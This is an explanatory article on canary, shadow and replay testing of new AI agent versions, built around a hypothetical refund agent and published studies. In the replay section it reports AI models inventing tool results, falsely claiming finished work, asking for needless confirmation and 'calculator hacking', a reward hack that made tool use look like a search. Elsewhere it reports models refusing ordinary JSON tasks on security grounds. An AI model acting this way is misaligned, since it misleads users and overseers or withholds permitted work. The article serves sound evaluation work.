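# Canary and Shadow Testing for New Versions of AI Agents

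## What canary and shadow testing are, and what counts as a new agent version

Canary release and shadow testing both test a new version of a program on real work before it replaces the old one. In a canary release, the operator sends the new version a small share of real requests, monitors the results, and then increases the share or withdraws the version. In shadow testing, the new version works on copies of live requests while the old version still serves everyone, and only the old version's outputs and actions take effect. Both methods were first developed for large online services. Developers now also use them for AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them plan, call tools such as a search engine or a payment system, observe the results and repeat. The *current version* is the one in use, the *candidate* is the one being tested to replace it, and a *regression*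 is anything the candidate does worse than the current version.

### The methods in ordinary software

A standard reference on canarying is Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground, because gas overcomes these small, fast-breathing birds sooner than it overcomes people. Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary and the rest is the control. Because the definition includes evaluation, a company that gives 5% of its users a new version but never compares them with the other 95% is doing a slow launch rather than canarying.

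Canary testing limits the harm a faulty version can do. If a candidate that fails on 20% of requests receives all the traffic, 20% of all requests fail. If it receives 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate from the fault is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. An increase that small can look like normal variation, so the operator has to count errors for each version separately. Google argues that canarying is worth the extra work because test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every request, so some defects always get through. In its experience, pushes of new code or new configuration trigger most incidents. This is relevant to agents because configuration makes up much of what defines them.

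Google calls shadow testing "traffic teeing". The operator copies incoming traffic and sends it to both the production system and the candidate. Users receive the production system's responses, and the candidate's are discarded, perhaps after being compared with the production responses. Google considers this harder to set up than a plain canary and weak for systems that carry state. For instance, if the two systems share a cache, the answers to the copied requests are already stored there, so the candidate looks faster than it is.

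Other release methods overlap with these two. *Offline evaluation* runs the candidate on prepared test cases, away from live users, and is called *replay* when the cases are recordings of past traffic. *A/B testing* splits users between two variants, usually to learn which serves them better, whereas a canary release makes the same kind of comparison to decide whether to continue a rollout. *Blue-green deployment* keeps two complete copies of a system and moves all the traffic from one to the other at once. This makes *rollback* (returning work to the earlier version) very quick, but the operator has to compare the two versions using results from different periods. A *feature flag* is a configuration switch that turns one behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new deployment, and an operator can use one to carry out a canary release.

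Teams that run agents often combine offline and online methods. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a card-management agent whose developers first checked each candidate version offline. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, read the agent's traces and assessed whether the agent had handed the customer to a human unnecessarily. The developers compared the candidate's failure rate with the first version's to decide whether to accept the change. Online, they tracked a customer satisfaction score and the self-service rate instead.

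Canary releases were routine for language-model features by 2024, at least at Microsoft. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 practitioners there, and every team they spoke to used them. New features moved through "rings", a series of audiences that began inside the company, and one participant recalled that a feature was "pretty buggy" in an early ring. A/B testing, which 36.7% of survey respondents had tried, was less common. Products then did things like draft slides and emails for a person to review, so the study is useful as history but has little bearing on software that issues payments by itself.

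### What makes up an agent version

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop that plans, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The language model plans, and the software around it turns the model's text into actions, feeds back the results, and gives the model access to tools and memory. An agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results on one task.

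An *agent version* is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, memory settings, retrieval data (the documents the agent can search) and surrounding software. Changing any part makes a new version. This is stricter than the usual practice in ordinary software. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as new code that makes an externally visible change, but an agent can change visibly without new code.

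Suppose a shop has a refund agent that runs on a model hosted by another company. The agent's instructions set out the refund policy, and it has tools to look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. The shop's programmers change nothing for a month.

- A manager adds a line to the prompt asking the agent to settle complaints in a single conversation. The agent stops asking for photographs of damaged goods, because waiting for a photograph usually means a second conversation.
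- Someone tidies the description of the refund tool, which is the text the model reads to work out how to call it, and drops the words "in cents". A refund of 40 dollars should go out as 4000. It now goes out as 40.
- The hosting company updates the model under the same name, and the updated model interprets "damaged on arrival" more generously.

All three are new versions, and the shop should test each of them as one. The second counts because wording of this kind can greatly affect how well an agent works. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A careless rewrite can presumably do as much harm, and the same article warns that bad descriptions send agents down completely wrong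 paths.

The third change is the hardest to catch because nobody at the shop did anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents for drift, points out that a provider's release is not a change event inside the organisation that uses the model, so ordinary change control misses it. The paper's remedy is to suspend the agent until it passes validation again. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control, describes a lighter routine. The operator pins the model (asks the provider for one named version), logs its identifier with every decision, and replays a set of recorded fault scenarios at each update. Even when pinned, hosted models may still change without notice.

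Keeping track of the whole combination is less common than one might expect. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) borrows two ideas from older software practice: the immutable revision, which nobody edits once it exists, and the baseline, a fixed set of revisions that belong together. Quessadda-Vial compared five commercial and open-source platforms for operating language-model applications. All five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in immutable baseline for the entire configuration. Quessadda-Vial has an interest in this comparison because the paper proposes a system to fill the gap. The practical concern is still sound, because a team that versions only its prompts can restore last month's prompt without recovering the rest of that month's agent configuration.

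### How far behaviour moves when one part changes

Two small experiments, one on models and one on prompts, give a rough idea of how large the problem is. Both examined single responses rather than running an agent with tools.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models: two versions of Haiku (3.5 and 4.5), two of Sonnet (4 and 4.5) and three of Opus (3, 4.5 and 4.6). This let them study both incremental updates, such as Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and moves between tiers, from the small Haiku models to the large Opus ones. The prompts asked for login and password code, code that checks input data, and structured output such as JSON, a text format that other programs read. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand through the web interface.

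Code for authentication and SQL database queries stayed stable across the models, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 stopped early with errors on JSON tasks, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript for one task that required Python. Several of these differences would not bother a human reader, but they would break a program that expects a particular format, and agents pass most of their output to programs.

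Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they interpret as a sign of a silent change by the provider. This inference is weak because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, and three to five runs per prompt are too few to distinguish an update from ordinary variation. The web interface also hid exact version identifiers. They call the exercise exploratory and list individual failures without pass rates, so it establishes that regressions of this kind occur, but not how often.

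The prompt experiment has firmer numbers. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) changed only the prompts of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One change added generic rules to the user's prompt, and another added a longer, "improved" system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's request). Commey tested each model on 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data as strict JSON, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following format instructions. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

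| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Longer system prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The generic rules took Qwen from 4 to 22 on extraction and from 26 to 9 on cited answers. A team that tested only extraction would have shipped that prompt. With 30 cases, the small differences in the table mean little (Llama's move from 19 to 22 could easily be luck), but the fall from 26 to 9 is well outside chance because Commey's 95% intervals for the two pass rates, roughly 70–95% and 17–48%, do not overlap. The evidence still has considerable limits. The models are small, each case ran once per condition, templates generated some of the cases,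 and one person wrote the prompts, tasks and checks. Larger models may be less sensitive to prompt changes. In other systems too, a prompt edit can probably help one task and harm another, and an average over tasks can hide the harm.

### Why agents are harder to release than ordinary software

Agents vary from run to run. Anthropic's engineers found that agents with identical prompts take different steps to reach the same answer; for example, one might search three sources and another ten. Commey notes that even with a model's randomness setting at zero, the hardware and the way the provider groups requests can change the output. If the current version approves a refund and the candidate refuses it, the cause may be the new version or chance. Testers can't tell which from a single pair of trajectories, so they need repeated runs and enough cases.

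They also carry state, both from step to step and from one session to the next. An agent may be forty minutes into a task when an update arrives, whereas an ordinary web request finishes in a moment. Anthropic runs old and new versions of its research system side by side and shifts traffic gradually so that an update does not disrupt agents already at work. Memory that lasts between sessions causes problems more slowly. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes schema drift, in which a tool's interface changes and the agent's stored notes on how to call it become wrong. In the refund example, the agent would still have a saved note about sending amounts in dollars after a switch to cents. State also makes versions harder to compare. Google gives the example of a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control. The canary's reply affects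 the second request, which changes the control's behaviour.

Agents also have *side effects*, which are lasting changes outside the agent itself, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Google's chapter warns against sending artificial traffic to a billing system, because the system might start charging real credit cards. Similarly, a shadow copy of the refund agent with a working payment tool would pay customers twice, so the operator has to block or simulate the tool. The test then no longer shows what the candidate's actions would have led to. In a canary release, the candidate's actions are real, so withdrawing it prevents further bad refunds but doesn't reverse those already paid.

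All of this gets more complicated when agents delegate. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits the user's question into parts, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and combines their results. It might do this, for example, to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. This structure is a *delegation tree*, with the user's question as the *root task* at the top. If one subagent returns a wrong name, that name can end up in the final answer. If other agents accept it and make further errors because of it, the result is a *cascading failure*. Anthropic's engineers also saw small changes to the lead agent alter the subagents' behaviour in ways they could not predict, so a new version of the lead agent can cause regressions in agents that nobody edited. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that connected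 agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

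## Shadow testing: running the new version on copied live traffic

An operator can shadow-test an ordinary web service by copying each request to the new version and discarding its reply. An agent needs more care because it acts through tools while it works, and discarding its final reply doesn't undo those actions. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses of language models in fields such as clinical research.

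### The procedure step by step

A customer writes to the refund agent from the previous section that a 40-dollar mug arrived broken. The shop wants to know how a new version of the agent would handle the complaint.

1. The shop's software copies the message, together with everything else the current version starts from, such as the conversation so far and any saved notes about this customer.
2. Both versions start work on the same input. The current version serves the customer as usual, and the candidate runs separately so that it can't slow the current version down.
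3. A layer of software between the candidate and its tools intercepts each tool call and decides whether to run it or answer it in some other way.
4. The software logs both trajectories in the same format, with every message, tool call, argument, result and time, plus the exact identity of each version.
5. A program, an LLM judge or a person compares the two logs.
6. The candidate's reply stays in the log and never reaches the customer. The shop also deletes any notes the candidate saved to memory, because otherwise its next shadow run would start from events that never happened.

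Comparing the logs takes the most thought. Comparing which tools each version called, in what order and with what arguments, is more useful than comparing text, because two correct emails can differ in every sentence. If the candidate has the faulty tool description from the previous section, its log shows a refund of 40 where the current version's shows 4000, and a simple program can flag the mismatch on the first such request.

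Comparing success rates alone can also mislead. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, give the example of a robot's grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It succeeds more often, and every grasp stays within the force limit. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the robot's recovery procedure relied on the skipped check. Their shadow software therefore records differences in outputs, rule violations, warnings and the overall course of the run.

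Some disagreement would appear even if the two versions were identical. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 short questions under different serving conditions. Changing only the number of prompts processed together from 1 to 50 changed the model's most likely first token (a word or piece of a word) on 1.0% of the questions. Switching to another serving program at the same numerical precision also changed it on 1.0%. A changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. A shadow copy usually runs on separate servers with different traffic, so some of its disagreements with the current version come from the test setup. The shop can estimate how many by running a second copy of the current version as the shadow. A later section covers the statistical tests for such paired results.

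A shadow test can cover a single component or the complete pipeline, according to *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), a paper on systems that look up documents before they answer. If the shop has changed only how its agent searches the refund policy, it can send copied queries to the old and new search components and compare the passages they return. This costs less than running the whole agent and involves no payments, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with the new passages.

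### Handling the candidate's tool calls

Tool calls that only read information can often go through to the real system. The candidate needs to see the real order for the mug, and looking it up normally changes nothing.

Timing can still spoil the comparison. Suppose the current version issues the refund three seconds before the candidate looks up the order. The candidate sees that the shop has already refunded the order and declines to pay again, so the log shows a disagreement that the test itself caused. One fix is to give the candidate the result that the current version received for the same lookup, but this works only for lookups that both versions make. Another is to let the candidate read a snapshot of the database from the moment the request arrived, if the database supports this.

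Reads can also have side effects. A credit check may cost money or leave a mark on the customer's file, opening a message may mark it as read, and a general database tool may be able to delete records as well as fetch them. The interception layer should therefore allow or block each call based on what it would do, and block any call that nobody has classified.

Calls that write, such as the refund and the email, must not reach the real systems. The operator has three ways to handle them, and each affects what the test can show.

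- **Block the call and return an error.** The candidate now believes the refund tool is broken. It may try again, apologise or hand the case to a human, so the rest of the run tests how it copes with an outage.
- **Record the call and end the run.** The log shows that the candidate tried to refund 4000 cents on this order. This is good evidence up to the first write, but the run contains nothing after it.
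- **Answer from a simulated tool.** The candidate receives a plausible confirmation with an invented refund number and carries on. The simulated tool has to remember what it has done. If the candidate looks up the order again and sees no refund, it may pay a second time, and the testers can't tell whether the fault lies in the candidate or the simulation.

A simulated tool that always succeeds also hides some of the worst faults. Real payment systems sometimes complete a payment and then time out before confirming it. An agent that responds to the timeout by paying again would appear to work correctly in a test where payments never time out.

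The controls have to be outside the candidate. If the shop instead told the candidate in its prompt not to make real payments, it would be testing a different agent version, which could still make them. Giving the shadow copy credentials that cannot issue refunds is also a sensible backup in case the interception layer misses a call. Calls that start another agent raise further problems, which a later section on delegation covers.

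### When the candidate takes a different path

Blocking the writes makes a shadow test safe, but once the candidate chooses a different action from the live version, real events no longer show what its choice would have led to.

In the broken-mug case, the current version looks up the order and asks the customer for a photograph. After receiving it, the current version issues the refund and emails a confirmation. The candidate looks up the same order and issues the refund immediately, without asking for a photograph. The photograph the customer sent to the current version shows that this mug was broken, so the candidate's early refund would have done no harm here. But it can't show how many people would claim for undamaged mugs once they learned that the shop gives refunds without checking.

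Shadow testing provides even less information in the opposite case, where the current version pays at once and the candidate asks for a photograph. No customer sees the candidate's request, so the test can't show whether a customer would have sent the photograph, given up or complained.

Such splits are common in long tasks. If the candidate picks the same action as the current version 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the two are still on the same path after 10 steps in about 60% of tasks (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and after 20 steps in about 36%. The actual figures depend on the agent and the task, but even a candidate that nearly always agrees will spend much of a long task in states the current version never reached.

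One remedy is to score only the next step. The tester gives the candidate the real history up to some point, asks for its next action, and compares that action with what the current version did. The tester then moves to the next point in the real history, regardless of what the candidate chose.

| Real history so far | Current version's next action | Candidate's next action |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Look up order | Look up order |
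| Complaint, order details | Ask for photograph | Issue refund |
| Complaint, order details, photograph | Issue refund | Issue refund |
| All of these, refund confirmed | Email customer | Email customer |

The advantage is that every comparison starts from a real event instead of an invented one. But although the candidate matches the current version on three of four steps, its one disagreement would have removed the check on every damage claim. Next-step scoring also returns the candidate to the current version's path after each step, so the test never shows how it handles situations that its own choices create. In the third row, the candidate gets credit for paying after seeing a photograph that it would never have requested itself. Someone also has to judge the disagreements, because the candidate's action may be better than the current version's.

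The other remedy is to let the candidate continue in a simulation. Once its path splits from the live version's, simulated tools answer its calls and a second language model plays the customer. The tester gets a complete trajectory with a final outcome, and can see mistakes that build up over several steps. But the outcome now depends on how realistic the simulation is, and increasingly so with each step. If the candidate asks for a photograph, the simulated customer may send a clear one straight away, while a real customer might reply two days later, photograph the wrong item or never answer. A favourable result may only mean that the simulated customers were easy to deal with. The next section covers OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which works from past traffic.

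Next-step scoring is the better way to find mistakes visible in the action itself, such as a wrong amount, a forbidden tool or a missing check. If the shop's policy requires a photograph, the refund in the second row violates it whatever the customer would have done next. Simulation is needed to compare outcomes, such as whether the candidate settles more complaints or pays out more money in total, and its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated customers are. A sensible combination is to score next steps on many real cases and simulate onwards from the disagreements that matter most.

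### A measured shadow stage, on a simulated robot

Qin and colleagues measure in unusual detail what a shadow stage adds to earlier testing, although their agent is a robot arm and the whole experiment runs in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The arm grasps objects, aligns them with a target and places them, and a separate software module controls each of these three skills. The part of the agent that plans and chooses skills never changes, so a new version here means a new version of one skill.

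The system registers each candidate module, checks its compatibility with the rest of the robot, tests it in an isolated sandbox, runs it in shadow mode, activates it, monitors it and, if necessary, rolls it back. The compatibility checks test whether the robot can still call the module, whether existing safety rules still cover what it does, whether its behaviour has shifted, and whether the robot can still recover when the module fails.

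For each skill, the researchers built six improved candidates and eight deliberately faulty ones. Some faulty candidates changed the format of their inputs, and others requested wider permissions, behaved more aggressively or weakened the recovery procedures. The initial screening blocked none of the 18 good candidates and 18 of the 24 faulty ones, leaving six for the later stages.

The main experiment compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades: never upgrading, installing every candidate immediately, and using the staged process. The researchers ran each policy with 15 random seeds, starting values that vary the simulated conditions. The table gives the averages for the final round.

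| Policy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Direct upgrade | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Staged upgrade | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is an installed candidate that leads to unsafe behaviour. The difference in unsafe activations between direct and staged upgrade is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). However, the researchers chose the candidates, and 57% of them were faulty, so a policy that installs everything was bound to do badly, and the 60% rate does not show how often upgrades would be bad in practice. The rate also did not climb steadily, since it had already reached 100% in round four.

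The staged process also gave up most of the improvement from upgrading. Its task completion rate was about 2 percentage points higher than with no upgrades, compared with about 7 points higher for direct upgrades. The 5.5-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), but Qin and colleagues say that 15 seeds were too few to settle the matter and treat the gap as a probable drawback of staging. Rejecting good candidates may explain part of it. In a further experiment that varied the strictness of the activation rules, the process caught every faulty candidate, yet the paper lists a "false-accept rate" of 54–64%, which is hard to reconcile with perfect detection. Qin and colleagues interpret the figure as stricter rules rejecting more candidates, including some good ones.

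To evaluate the shadow stage, the researchers used five seeds and counted the regressions that each kind of test detected. The sandbox found 60% and the shadow stage found the other 40%. Per seed, the sandbox caught 24 cases of policy drift (behaviour moving towards or past the limits of the safety rules), 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery. It caught no cases of retry instability, in which a module keeps repeating an action. The shadow stage found 8 of those and another 17 cases of policy drift. These 25 cases are about a third of the detections listed, and the rest of the 40% is presumably additional stalls, which the paper mentions without giving a number. The percentages cover only regressions that one of the two tests detected, so they don't show how many both missed.

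Retry problems appeared only in shadow testing because they depended on the timing of live observations, which the sandbox did not reproduce. A language-model agent could easily have a similar problem. A candidate might behave well when a test tool answers instantly, but call the real tool five times when it takes eight seconds to answer.

To estimate what the shadow stage contributed, the researchers removed it from the process. Unsafe activations rose from 0 to 6.2%, while task success barely changed (67.7% to 67.2%). They calculated these figures mostly from the logs of the full process, assuming that removing one stage leaves the others unchanged.

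The rollback test also used five seeds, with 48 attempts per seed. After activating a candidate, the researchers disturbed the robot with sensor noise, unfamiliar object positions, delayed movements or all three together. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts according to the results table (the abstract gives 79.8%). The test used a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly, but a real arm might be holding something when the rollback starts.

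This is limited evidence for language-model agents. The faults were planted, the checks targeted the same kinds of fault, and the "live" traffic was simulated. More importantly, the experiment avoided the problem of diverging paths. Two versions can't control one arm, so the shadow candidate ran in a parallel simulator. A physics simulator can work out where a dropped block lands whichever version dropped it, but no comparable simulator can predict how a customer will react. The result supports running a shadow stage after sandbox testing, because the two stages found different faults, but the 40% figure should not be applied to refund or coding agents.

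### A promotion procedure with a shadow stage

Wu and Xu describe more precisely how a shadow test can fit into the decision to release. They focus on the *kernel*, their term for the program that runs a model's weights. Changing the kernel is one way to create a new agent version. They propose that operators write a "contract" in advance, stating how far a new kernel may differ from a trusted reference, on which kinds of request, and what to do when it exceeds a limit.

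The candidate first runs on a fixed set of prompts, divided into groups. A severe violation stops it there, and a moderate one either blocks promotion or sends the affected group of requests to a safer configuration. The candidate then enters a shadow stage, because real traffic has batch sizes and prompt lengths that a fixed test set lacks. A canary release follows, and the candidate takes over completely if it stays within the contract for a set period. The operator still checks a sample of requests against the reference after that.

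During the canary release, a single health score measures how close the candidate is to exceeding any limit in the contract. For each limit, the software divides the measured value by the maximum allowed, and the score is 1 minus the largest of these ratios. Suppose the contract allows the first token to change on up to 2% of prompts and a response time of up to 50 milliseconds. If the candidate measures 1.4% and 45 milliseconds, the ratios are 0.70 and 0.90, and the score is 0.10. A score below zero means the candidate has exceeded at least one limit. Because the score uses the largest ratio, a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another. The operator sets a minimum score for promotion and a lower score that triggers a return to the reference.

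Wu and Xu tested only the offline part of this, so the shadow and canary stages remain a proposal. In their offline tests, the contract allowed at most 15% of the prompts in any group to exceed a limit on how far the token probabilities shifted. Three lower-precision kernels passed over all 500 prompts, with 9.4% to 11.4% over the limit, but failed on the 62 prompts where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, with 27.4% to 33.9% over it. A shop that averages its shadow results over all refund requests could likewise miss a candidate that goes wrong mainly on borderline damage claims.

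### What shadow testing costs

Copying every request roughly doubles the computation because both versions process it. Repeated runs, LLM judges and simulated customers add to the cost, and real lookup tools must handle twice as many queries. Wu and Xu suggest checking only a sample of the traffic to limit the cost. Copying one request in ten adds about 10% to the cost of running the agent, but rare faults then take longer to appear. If a fault affects one request in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance of including no affected requests.

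Shadow testing also creates privacy risks, because it makes a second record of what customers wrote and what the agent looked up about them. The privacy risks Zhou lists for language-model features include logs that keep sensitive prompts longer than the organisation has authorised, and outside model providers that process data in ways that conflict with consent or with rules on where the data may be stored. A shadow test can cause both problems. If the candidate uses a different company's model, every copied complaint goes to a company that the customer may never have agreed to deal with. Zhou recommends testing that logs mask sensitive content while keeping enough detail to investigate an incident. Masking the input as well would protect customers further, but the candidate would then receive a different request from the current version.

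A shadow test also can't measure how people react to the candidate, because nobody sees its answers. The shop can learn that the candidate's emails are shorter and that it asks for fewer photographs, but not whether customers understand the emails, write back angrily or come to trust the agent too much. For features that directly influence what users do, Zhou recommends limited rollouts with stopping rules fixed in advance. These rollouts can measure user satisfaction, how long people take to finish a task, and safety incidents or near misses.

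## Replaying past traffic before release

A shadow test needs live traffic and has to keep pace with it. In a replay, the operator can give the candidate recorded requests at any time and reuse the same recordings on the next candidate. But recordings go out of date. A candidate that looks up the broken-mug order a month later will find it already refunded, so the shop has to save its tools' original responses or simulate them.

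OpenAI replays past traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. They were judging their own employer's method, but they publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and scoring rules and reported the unfavourable results too.

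### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed account details and identifying information. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point and deletes everything that follows, including the old model's reply.
2. The candidate writes a new reply to the same message.
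3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team fixes the grading instructions, and an LLM judge grades each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

The last step is unusual. A score of 94% on a set of difficult prompts can show whether a candidate is better or worse than its predecessor, but not how often users will see a bad reply. A forecast of 15 bad replies per 100,000 estimates that rate, and developers can check it against real traffic.

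The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about ordinary chat.

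### How close the forecasts came

The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. These cases come from three launches and include only harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Without that cut-off, the gap is smaller, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27, according to the appendix by Williams and colleagues. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a direction. When the researchers added the conduct categories, again counting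 only large changes, replay was right 84% of the time.

To judge the forecast rates themselves, the researchers used *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 bad replies per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. The measure suits rare behaviours because a forecast of 5 per 100,000 is only 0.005 percentage points below a real rate of 10, yet twice as many users get a bad reply as the developer expected. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half a case to each count, so no cases in 200,000 replies becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

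The median error was 1.5×, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the article that accompanied the paper. Some forecasts had much larger errors. The table covers six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Rates are in cases per 100,000 replies, and the errors are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
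|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

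Replay did best in the first row, where it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than replay's predictions.

Over all 20 categories combined, replay did not beat that assumption. It scored better in 11 of them, but the formal test showed no sign of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). The test's score measures how surprising the real count was, given the forecast, and gives more weight to common behaviours. Replay scored much worse on false statements and calculator hacking, which outweighed its better score on tool results.

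Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and these are the categories a developer most needs to know about. But this comparison favors replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in those categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Replay beat the forecast in three of the nine categories that changed less.

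The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little further. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The main results use the second set. The first set also scored better than the difficult prompts, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). For the second set, the p-value was 0.006 at first and rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected a mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. They say this corrected figure should not count as confirmation.

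### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay differs from the real service. The researchers separated these two causes of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were then the same as in real use, so any remaining error came from the replay.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from that serving real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Any operator can run the same check by replaying past traffic through the current version, which works like using a second copy of that version as the shadow. If last month's complaints lead to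 twice as many refunds in this replay as the shop really paid, the candidate's results can't be trusted yet.

An imperfect replay can still help compare two versions, because a fault in the simulation tends to distort both in the same way. OpenAI used this approach in July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the model's system card (its safety report), OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, and forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The significance threshold was lenient, since one unchanged category in ten would pass it by chance. OpenAI also reported in the card that it had changed its simulation too much to check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. A forecast loses much of its advantage over a test score if nobody can check it afterwards, so a team that relies on replay should keep the old software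 until it has scored the old forecasts.

The requests also change over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also editing its instructions to the models during that time. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using the most recent ones would probably have been better.

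### Finding a fault that nobody had listed

*Calculator hacking* appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, so a user could wrongly think it had looked up the answer. Calculator hacking is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

No test for this behaviour existed because no earlier model was known to show it. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5's conversations, their automated audit found the behaviour. They conclude that the audit would have revealed it before launch, although this is counterfactual because GPT-5.1 had already been released with the fault. The result still shows that replay can reveal a fault absent from the old recordings, because the new model writes its own replies to the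 ordinary requests in them.

Testing the audit on one common fault gives only weak evidence of its sensitivity, as the researchers acknowledge. The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and from this they conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of cases, or one in 35,000. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and nobody has tested that assumption on a rarer or better hidden fault.

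Sample size limits what replay can find, even with a perfect audit. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a fault whose true rate is 3 divided by the sample size. A shop with 6,000 recorded complaints could expect to see a fault that affects one complaint in 2,000, but could easily miss anything rarer. To find rare and severe failures, developers still need tests that deliberately provoke them.

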